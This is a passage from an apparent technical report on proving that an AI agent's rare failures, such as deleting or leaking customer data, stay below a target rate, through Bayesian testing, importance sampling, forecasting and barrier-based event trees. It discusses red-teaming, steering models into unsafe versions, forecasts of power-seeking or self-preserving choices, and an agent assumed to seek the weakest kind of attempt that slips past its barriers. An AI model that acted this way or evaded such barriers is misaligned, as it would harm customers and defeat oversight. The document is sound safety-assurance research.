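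For the agent, *p* is one in a million. Suppose the engineering goal is one in ten million and the developer wants 99% confidence. The table also gives the chance that an agent exactly at the engineering goal would complete the test without a failure.

| Prior confidence *θ* in the engineering goal | Clean tests needed | Chance that an agent at the goal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8 million | 83% |
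| 90% | 2.7 million | 77% |
| 50% | 5.1 million | 60% |
| 10% | 7.5 million | 47% |
| 1% | 10.2 million | 36% |
| Zero-failure bound (no prior) | 4.6 million | 63% |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing needed by more than 40%, but the engineering goal also has to be well below the target. If the goal were one in two million, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 4.8 million clean tests, more than the classical number. Lowering the goal from one in ten million to one in a hundred million only reduces the requirement from 2.7 million tests to 2.4 million.

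Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim that the failure rate is below *ε*. The assessor specified nothing about rates below *ε*, so the least favourable prior puts no probability there.

### Why a weak prior can cost more than none

In this example, prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if *θ* is above about 61%. It seems odd, but an assessor who is 50% confident in the agent needs more tests than one who states no prior at all.

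The classical test doesn't give the chance that an agent that passes is still above the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the agents tested are bad.

Suppose 1,000 agents take the classical test of 4.6 million tasks. A hundred are good and fail once per ten million tasks, while 900 are bad and fail slightly more than once per million, which is the least favourable case for *θ* = 10%. About 63 of the good agents and 9 of the bad ones pass. About one in eight of the agents that pass is therefore bad, so an assessor who began with 10% confidence that an agent was good should have 87.5% confidence after it passes the "99%" test. Leaving out the prior shortens the test, but whoever approves the agent still has to decide how much to trust the result.

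### The application to self-driving cars

RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues used the method to rework this figure, with an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take a little over three years to drive the shorter distance and almost 22 years to drive the longer one.

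The results are much worse once someone has died. To show that the cars cause no more than about 8.7 deaths per billion miles after 43 deaths, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles. The conservative method needs 79 billion, even if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the engineering goal. A failure changes which prior is least favourable. When every test is clean, that prior puts the assessor's 90% exactly at the engineering goal. After a failure, it puts the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, because a nearly perfect car would hardly ever fail, so a death is strong evidence against a rate that low. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at one death per 10¹⁵ miles rather than zero, since a tyre or an engine can always fail.

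The same thing happens to the agent. Suppose the assessor assumes that no agent can fail less often than once in ten billion tasks. With 90% prior confidence and one failure in the test, the developer needs 11.6 million tests, compared with 6.6 million by the classical method. If the assessor sets no minimum failure rate, a single failure reduces worst-case confidence to zero, because the 90% might have rested entirely on the possibility that the agent was perfect, which the failure has ruled out.

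Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a vehicle that has been replaced by a new version, which a later section takes up.

### From confidence to the chance of failure

A customer may care less about confidence in a target than about the chance that the next task will fail. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case for an expert who has doubt *x* that the failure rate is below *y* and won't say anything more. In that case, the failure rate is *y* with probability 1 − *x*, and with probability *x* the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next task can therefore be as high as

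(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For a claim of one in a million held with 99% confidence, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.000001, so the chance of a serious failure on the next task could be just over one in 100, about 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To bring this chance down to one in a million, the expert could claim a rate of one in ten million, but would need to be 99.99991% confident in that claim. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would express confidence above 99.999%, and say that others wouldn't believe them if they did.

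An agent that fails on every task would fail its first test, so even a short test removes most of this pessimism. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure is about 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, it is 0.057%, close to the original claim of 0.05%. By the same calculation, the agent's worst-case probability of failure falls from one in 100 to 38 in a million after 100 tests without a failure, 4.7 in a million after 1,000 and 1.4 in a million after 10,000. The agent completes 10,000 tasks in about a quarter of an hour.

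These tests have to be new. If the 99% confidence is already based on millions of clean results, the assessor can't count those results again, and should instead start from the belief held before those tests and update it once. Even new tests can't remove doubt about the grader.

The worst prior depends on the question. In the derivation above, the question was whether the agent meets its target, and the worst prior put the doubt at a failure rate just above that target. When the question is how likely the next task is to fail, the worst prior before testing puts the doubt at certain failure. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior from one question for another gives an answer that is too optimistic. A safety case that makes several numerical claims therefore needs a separate calculation for each.

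### Stating more than one belief

Sometimes the evidence supports more than one statement about the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lets the assessor divide the possible failure rates into several ranges and give a probability to each. Every prior that fits these probabilities gives a chance that the software will handle its next *m* demands without a failure, and the paper's theorem finds the lowest such chance. As the assessor adds more and narrower ranges, this result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

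Their main example shows how much a complete prior can add unnoticed. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 4,602 clean demands are enough to predict with 99% probability that the next 46 will also be clean. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges: below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and everything higher. The same prediction then required 46,861 clean demands. Across all the claims and ranges they tried, the number required was between about 39,000 and 52,000.

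The uniform prior is less harsh than it looks. It gives the software only a one in a million chance of failing less than once per million demands, but it spreads most of the doubt over very high failure rates, which a few demands without a failure rule out. The conservative calculation can place the same doubt on much lower rates, which are harder to rule out.

Salako and Muhammad also found that an assessor who expects some failures needs at least three ranges. With only two, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, no matter how many demands the software has handled correctly. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. This requirement matters for AI systems because nobody expects them to be perfect.

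*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also applies sets of priors to language models. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for its neighbours, and the operating profile determines how much each subdomain counts towards the total. Because the choice of a single prior is often controversial, the method reports the range of answers that a set of priors produces. However, it assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that work by agents, whose steps depend on one another through memory and tools, needs a fundamentally different model. Their experiments also use benchmark datasets, which are far too small to reveal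 failures as rare as the invented agent's.

### Can anyone justify *θ* for a neural network?

All of these savings depend on *θ*, and it is hard to see what evidence would support a figure such as 90% for a large neural network. With conventional safety software, an assessor can check how engineers derived the design from its requirements and what their verification found. Zhao and colleagues accept that most established methods of this kind cannot be used with machine learning.

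They suggest that the assessor instead look at what fraction of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be as safe as their developers had hoped. The developer of the agent could collect this record, because one month of use without a failure (30 million tasks) would show with 95% confidence that a version meets the engineering goal of one failure in ten million tasks. But the record grows by only one version every three months. If the assessor treats each version as a single test and applies the zero-failure bound, five good versions in a row support a *θ* of only about 55%, and twenty support 86%. The developer would need seven good versions, or almost two years of releases, before this evidence reduced the testing needed. Even then, the record would be relevant only if the new version came from much the same training process as the old ones.

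Expert judgement is quicker but less consistent. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to assess a safety function from a European nuclear research project. After the experts had heard a presentation, asked for more information and discussed their decisions, three still gave the system a very high failure rate, while the others were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands. If experts disagree this much about a conventional system and a fairly modest target, a *θ* for a neural network based only on expert opinion deserves little weight. Salako and Muhammad regard the best way to obtain such beliefs from varied evidence as an open question.

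A more promising reply is to attach *θ* to something simpler than the network. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a car with a separate safety system that can stop the car without machine learning. Engineers did something similar at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the main protection system's software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the less demanding figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

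For the agent, the simpler part might be a storage system that keeps every deleted file for 30 days. Most deletions would then no longer be permanent, whatever the network did. An assessor might even think there is some chance that such a system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a simple design is completely right than a belief that a complex one fails extremely rarely. In their example of one failure in 2,000 demands, 500 clean demands bring the worst case down to 0.051% if the expert allows no chance that the system is free of faults, but to 0.004% if the expert is 90% confident that it is.

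This reply has limits. Stored copies don't help with leaked data, and software that recognises leaks is much harder to verify than software that keeps files. Zhao and colleagues add that changing the learning part of a system also changes the failures that the safety system has to catch. The tests may also not be independent. A formula from Salako and Zhao implies that an assessor who is 90% sure that a system is perfect can reach 99% confidence that it meets its target only if the chance that the tests are positively correlated is below about 0.9%.

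The dispute over *θ* matters less when tasks are short. The number of tests needed depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so even an assessor who gives the agent a 1% chance of meeting its engineering goal needs only 10.2 million clean tests, or about ten days of the agent's normal work. A regulator could set a low *θ* for every new version and let the developer run the extra tests. But when each task costs $200, raising *θ* from 50% to 90% saves the developer about $490 million. The developer therefore has the strongest reason to argue for a high *θ* when nobody can afford the tests that would check it.

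## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be estimated?

At $200 per task, testing the agent for a failure rate of one in a million tasks costs hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly all of it spent on tasks where nothing goes wrong. Rare-event estimation methods are designed to need fewer runs. Some include more of the dangerous cases in the test, some extrapolate from near misses, and some calculate the failure rate from the model's internal workings.

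These methods usually produce an *estimate*, a best guess at the failure rate. A safety case needs a *bound*, an upper limit that holds with a stated confidence. After 3 million tests with no failures, for example, the estimate is zero but the bound is one in a million. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which is about ordinary software, gives the opposite case, where an estimated failure rate of 0.003 doesn't by itself show how confident anyone can be that the true rate is above a limit of 0.001.

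### Testing the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* deliberately tests dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for having done so. If a task *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure on it counts as

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

failures. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of tests.

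In the mix of tasks from the first section, the agent fails on one in 20,000 tasks with administrator rights and one in ten million routine tasks, or 0.6 per million overall. Suppose the developer runs one million tests, half of them on administrator tasks:

| Type of task | Share of real use | Share of tests | Weight of a failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 25 |
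| Routine | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.05 |

With 25 administrator failures and no routine ones, the estimate is 25 × 0.02 per million, or 0.5 per million. An ordinary test would need about 42 million tasks to produce 25 failures. The estimate is slightly below the true rate of 0.6 per million because it misses routine failures, which contribute 0.1 per million. The test has only a 5% chance of producing a routine failure, which would add almost 2 per million to the estimate. The developer runs the test only once, so these errors don't cancel out as they would over many repetitions.

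Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the developer misjudges which tasks are likely to fail. Suppose the developer uses 90% of the tests on administrator tasks, but the agent also fails on two in a million routine tasks, perhaps because it misreads an unusual date format. The true rate is then about 2.5 per million. With only 100,000 routine tests, there is an 82% chance that none of them fails, in which case the estimate stays at around 0.5 per million. The estimate would also look precise because it is based on about 45 administrator failures, and the developer could not tell from the results that it is five times too low.

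### A certified bound from DNV and Berkeley

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that remains valid when the developer misjudges where failures occur. Their team comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV wants to use the method for embodied AI, such as drones and autonomous vessels. It has three stages:

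1. The tester runs a simulation from many starting conditions and fits a simple statistical model that predicts where failures lie.
2. The tester draws a share *α* of the final tests from the predicted failure region and the rest from normal operation.
3. The tester weights the failures and calculates the bound.

Because a share 1 − *α* of the tests always comes from normal operation, no failure can have a weight above *W* = 1/(1 − *α*). Let *Z* be the importance-sampling estimate, *V* the variance of the weighted results, *N* the number of tests and *β* the accepted chance of error. The bound is

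*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1)).

The second term allows for the scatter in the observed results. The third allows for failures that the test may have missed, so it depends on the largest possible weight.

Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that must brake behind another and a simulated drone that must stay within a range of heights. For the car, whose true failure probability was about 0.00845, the new bound approached the true value faster than the usual bound from ordinary random tests. For the drone, whose true failure probability was about 0.0137, a million tests gave a bound of 0.0138 with the new method and 0.0143 with the usual one. The predicted failure region missed some of the drone's failures, so they drew only 15% of the tests from that region and the rest from normal operation.

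Both of these systems fail about once in 100 runs, roughly 10,000 times as often as the agent is allowed to. At very low failure rates, the third term makes up most of the bound. In the example with one million tests and 25 administrator failures, the estimate is 0.5 per million, but the 95% bound is almost 18 per million, and the third term accounts for 17 of those. Even with no failures, the developer would need about 17 million tests to lower the bound to one in a million, compared with 3 million for ordinary testing.

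A better formula, which calculates a separate bound for each type of task and adds them up, lowers the total only to about 8 per million, nearly all of it from the 500,000 routine tests. Testing some tasks more often than customers use them means testing others less often. If the failures could be anywhere, they could be among the less-tested tasks, where a targeted test is less likely to find them than an ordinary one. No choice of test cases can avoid this, so without other evidence importance sampling can't do better than the 3 million clean tests.

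The other evidence has to show that some tasks are safe. If engineers can prove that the agent cannot delete or send customer data during routine tasks, only the 1% of tasks that are administrator tasks matter. A failure rate of one in 10,000 on those tasks is low enough to meet the overall target. Showing this takes about 30,000 clean tests. At $200 each, they cost $6 million instead of $600 million. Most of the saving comes from the proof about permissions, which engineers can check without understanding the neural network.

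The cap on the weights holds by construction, but the bound also depends on other conditions. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* lists a simulator that is close enough to reality, a correct description of normal operation and sound statistics. The tester must also be able to calculate *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Nobody knows the probability of a particular customer request, but the developer can draw tests at random from past administrator tasks and past routine tasks. The ratio then depends only on how common each type of task is, which the developer can find in usage records.

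### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A language model can also answer the same request differently each time, so a developer can apply importance sampling to its answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with public weights on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer.

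Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer attempts by building an unsafe version of the model. They measure how the model's internal activations differ between safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference to its activations while it writes. The unsafe version produces harmful answers much more often. If it is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

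The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can, or the estimate will miss some failures. Angell and colleagues ensure this by, for example, mixing the two models' probabilities for each token. That makes the estimate correct on average, but it doesn't usefully cap the weights. With an equal mixture, the weight can double at every token, so an answer of 100 tokens could have a weight of more than 10³⁰. A developer who wanted a bound like DNV's could instead choose one of the two models at random to write each whole answer, which would cap the weight at 2. For an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task, a few heavily weighted runs could still dominate the estimate.

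Each of these estimates also applies to only one request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one request is weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

### Approaching a rare failure in steps

*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare failure through a series of less rare events. The tester runs 1,000 cases, scores how close each came to failing and keeps the worst 10%. The tester then makes small changes to those cases to produce a new set of 1,000, all at least as close to failing as the cut-off, and repeats the process. If 10% of the sixth set are failures, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, after about 6,000 runs.

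In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed only the models' answers, not their weights or token probabilities. For the commercial models, they estimated how often an answer would exceed a given length, which wastes computing. For the open-weight models, they also studied endless repetition. They could make an estimate from as few as 200 runs.

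Eshra and colleagues created prompts by drawing random numbers and converting them into strings of tokens, using a separate language model's vocabulary. They could define this distribution of prompts exactly and reuse it to compare models, but a different vocabulary gave different probabilities. The prompts were nothing like customer requests, and the researchers say the figures are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

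Length is also an unusually convenient score, because an answer has to become long before it becomes extremely long. The agent's developer would need a similar measure of how close a task came to destroying data, such as how many of the necessary steps the agent took. If some failures happen without warning signs, the tester will discard the cases that might have led to them. The estimate is a bound only if every important kind of failure has a path through the intermediate levels and the small changes explore those paths thoroughly. Agreement between repeated runs is some evidence of this, but every run could miss the same path.

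*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar warning about certificates that bound an agent's chance of completing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. These certificates are valid only under assumptions that audits don't test, about how the task is modelled and how results carry over from one setting to another. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified number of attempts.

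### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Developers can also try to predict failures that no test has produced. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular harmful behaviour. A request that elicits the behaviour once in 100 attempts and one that does so once in 100,000 will both probably look harmless in a single test, though the first is 1,000 times as likely to produce it.

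The riskiest requests often account for most of the harm. Suppose ten of the agent's million daily tasks each have an elicitation probability of 1%, and the rest each have a probability of one in a billion. The ten tasks contribute 0.1 expected failures a day, and the other 999,990 together contribute about 0.001. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. The developer therefore needs to know how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of tasks increases.

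Jones and colleagues forecast this growth as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in the test.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. For the ten highest scores, plot the score against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a fraction of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests expected in deployment.

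The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the plot is close to a straight line far enough into the tail.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 tasks and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, a quarter off the exponent. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 tasks, about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000 and about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3%, for the million tasks the agent does in a day. But if the highest probability among the 1,000 tasks were 10⁻⁶·⁴, the forecast for a million would be only 0.05%.

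Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using machine-written requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most experiments, this was the probability that the model would write one specific harmful text, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without waiting for the text to appear.

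The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were better with more data, and when Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

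They also ran a smaller test closer to real use, in which they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In another experiment, they forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability on a question were off by an average of five percentage points.

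None of these forecasts is a bound. The main method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. To turn a forecast into a bound, a developer would have to assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data and that deployment requests come from the same source as the test requests. The developer would also have to allow for error in the fitted line. The developer can check the tail's shape by fitting the line to a small sample and comparing it with a larger one, as Jones and colleagues did, but their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 test tasks to the agent's 365 million tasks a year means extrapolating over more than five and a half orders of magnitude, and only a test with 365 million tasks could check the whole range. Jones and colleagues did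 not study what happens when the kind of request changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

Later work tries to improve both the data and the model. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure the probability that a request elicits any harmful answer, rather than one chosen text, and then forecast the risk from unseen requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents to make forecasts of their worst cases more accurate. It randomly splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment. The developer then needs fresh tasks to check the result, since training has already rewarded good forecasts on the old ones. The fitted line describes only one version of the system, so the developer has to fit it again after retraining.

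### Calculating the rate from the model's internals

The methods described so far rely mostly on the network's outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a network's internal activations could be used to estimate the probability of an output that never appears in the test. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour in AI.

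Wu and Hilton used three very small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens of a certain kind, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

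Two of their methods used importance sampling. One changed each input token's probability separately, according to how much the token favoured the target output. The other moved through possible inputs by replacing one token at a time.

The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the target token. The better method records the values just before the model's final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns the records from 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token.

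The two importance-sampling methods performed best, followed by the recombination method. The fourth method, which fitted a simple bell curve, was barely better than always giving the same number. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is promising because it doesn't have to find an input that causes the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random immediately gives an estimated probability of one in 2²⁵⁶.

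The ranking depends on how the scoring treats errors. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when a method estimates zero for something that can happen, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the failure rate couldn't do that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

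Parulekar and Liu added a method that applies splitting to the internal activations. When over- and underestimates counted about the same, it was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. A safety assessor might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but that tendency doesn't guarantee an overestimate, and nobody has shown that it would persist in a larger model.

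The recombination method would give a correct probability, apart from sampling error, if the two parts were independent. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and for rare events this can make the estimate wrong by a large factor. Suppose the agent leaks data only if it attempts a leak, a filter misses it and a permission check also fails, and each of these happens in one task in 100. If they are independent, the agent leaks data once per million tasks. If all three tend to happen on the same odd file format, the rate could be as high as one in 100, which is the only safe bound without evidence of independence.

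The Alignment Research Center has since adopted a more general goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. It wants an algorithm that reads a network's structure and estimates its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The algorithm would use an explanation of the network written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network itself and unreadable to humans. Matching random sampling wouldn't be enough to estimate rare failures, because random samples are unlikely to include them. But the researchers expect that a method that can always match sampling will do much better than it on trained networks, because these have a lot of structure to exploit.

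They have done this for some untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. Its advantage over sampling grows as the event becomes rarer. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation.

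A trained network is much harder because training creates patterns that these approximations ignore. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that even matching random sampling on a trained model with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. The agent's network would have billions of parameters. In *returning to arc*, the center's returning executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend the next six months mainly on it.

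These calculations give a bound only if someone proves a limit on the error from everything the approximation leaves out. Wu and Hilton compared their estimates with brute-force sampling, but this works only when the event is common enough to observe, so researchers cannot use it to check estimates of much rarer failures in a large model. A theorem about average error over random weights also gives little information about the error for one trained network.

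### What adversarial search can prove

Developers also use *red-teaming*, in which people or other models search for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teaming can find in an afternoon a failure that random testing would take years to find. Finding the failure proves that it is possible and gives engineers a case to study.

Finding a failure by searching for it doesn't show how often it will happen. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss important ones because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. The number of failures found depends on the searchers' skill and effort as well as on the system.

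A discovered failure can still support a lower bound on the failure rate if the developer knows how common such cases are. Suppose a red team finds that the agent deletes the wrong files on 20% of tasks involving a certain type of backup folder, and usage records show that one task in 100,000 involves such a folder. The agent then fails at least twice per million tasks, so its safety claim is false. Finding no failures would not give the developer an upper bound in the same way.

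Search can also help with estimation. Wu and Hilton explain that any red-teaming method becomes an importance-sampling method if the tester can calculate how likely the method was to choose each input and how likely that input is in real use. Human red-teamers can't state these probabilities for their ideas, but the developer can use what they find to decide which types of task to test more often, then draw tasks of those types at random.

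The failure rate under ordinary use is of little use if an attacker can also find the failure. An attacker who discovers that a certain request makes the agent leak data can send it 1,000 times a day, even if no honest customer would make that request in a billion tasks.

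## What can be shown by assuming the worst?

A developer can also assume that the agent will misbehave, and show that a barrier would block the action or that the agent lacks the skill to cause the harm. In *conservative scenario analysis*, the developer lists the ways in which harm could occur and gives each step a pessimistic probability, so that the total is an upper bound on the risk. The developer doesn't have to estimate how often the agent misbehaves, and the bound can still hold if an attacker triggers a rare failure on purpose.

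The main reason to assume the worst is that good behaviour in tests can't rule out rare exceptions. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the AI safety researcher Sam Bowman says he is fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions. But he doesn't think anyone can rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character.

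### Worst cases in nuclear safety

American nuclear regulators started with worst cases because they had no usable probabilities. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller that wanted an empty zone around every reactor. The zone's radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor making weapons plutonium at Hanford needed five miles. The committee said its ignorance made this caution necessary. However, the zones around some of Hanford's reactors extended beyond the site, and the rule soon proved unworkable even there, in a remote area.

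Regulators came to rely on *design-basis accidents*, originally called "maximum credible accidents". A designer listed the events that could credibly lead to a major release of radiation, such as a loss of outside power, and added safety features to cope with them. A meteor strike was possible but not credible, so the designer could ignore it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the aim as finding justified worst-case events that bound all the others, such as the largest credible tsunami. This method requires someone to judge which events are credible, rather than calculate a probability.

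Engineers who wanted probabilities used two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works backwards to its causes, which are joined by OR gates if any one of them is enough and by AND gates if all of them have to occur. An *event tree* starts with a first event, such as a power cut, and traces what could follow, branching on whether each safety system works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that analysts typically use an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees to work out how likely each safety system is to fail.

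The nuclear industry took fault trees from aerospace, where engineers had used them for the Minuteman missile. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, limited data and the possibility of unforeseen mishaps made the overall probabilities so unreliable that engineers used them only to compare designs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear power plants. It used realistic values where it could, rather than worst-case ones. It found that large losses of coolant, the classic design-basis accident, mattered less than people had thought, and that small ones mattered more. A review led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method, but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires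 and human error. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, a small loss of coolant, the type of accident the study had found to matter more than people thought, led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

AI researchers have begun to build similar models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits representative scenarios into steps and uses benchmarks to help estimate the probabilities. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that researchers still have few ways to assign probabilities to AI scenarios or compare their importance systematically.

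### An event tree for the agent

Suppose the agent tries to destroy or leak customer data in every task. Two barriers, A and B, are meant to block these attempts. In a test of 1,000 attempts, barrier A misses four. Its true miss rate could be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence), which the developer rounds up to 1 in 100. The developer uses the same upper bound for barrier B. The developer also keeps backups of deleted files. Restoring a file from backup fails at most 1 time in 100, but backups don't help against leaks.

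At each barrier the event tree splits into a branch where the barrier stops the attempt and a branch where it doesn't. The table follows the path on which every barrier fails:

| Step | Destroying data | Leaking data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts it | 1 | 1 |
| Barrier A misses the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Barrier B misses the attempt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Stored copies don't undo the harm | 1 in 100 | 1 |
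| **Harm per task, if the steps are independent** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 10,000** |

Because the developer assumes the agent behaves as badly as it can, the bound is the higher of the two figures, not their average. One leak per 10,000 tasks means 100 leaks a day, 100 times the claimed limit.

The developer could close this gap with a third barrier against leaks that also misses at most 1 in 100. The proof about permissions from the previous section would work too, because only the 1% of tasks with administrator rights would then allow an attempt, which would lower the bound to one in a million. Neither solution needs evidence about what the agent is inclined to do, which is why a later section discusses whether such arguments still hold after retraining.

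This approach looks cheap. With three barriers, the developer needs about 410 tests of each, with no misses, to be 95% confident in all three miss rates at once. At $200 per test, that costs about $250,000, compared with $600 million for 3 million complete tasks.

The tests have to include the attempts that the barriers handle worst. A barrier that misses 1 in 100 attempts on average might miss 1 in 5 of one particular kind, so an agent that makes only that kind of attempt would get past it 20% of the time. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a red team to look for the best strategies available to users and models. Nuclear engineers mostly don't have this problem, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, because equipment failures aren't aimed at the weakest safeguard.

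### When barriers fail together

The multiplication in the event tree is valid only if the barriers fail independently. In general, the chance that both barriers miss an attempt is

P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

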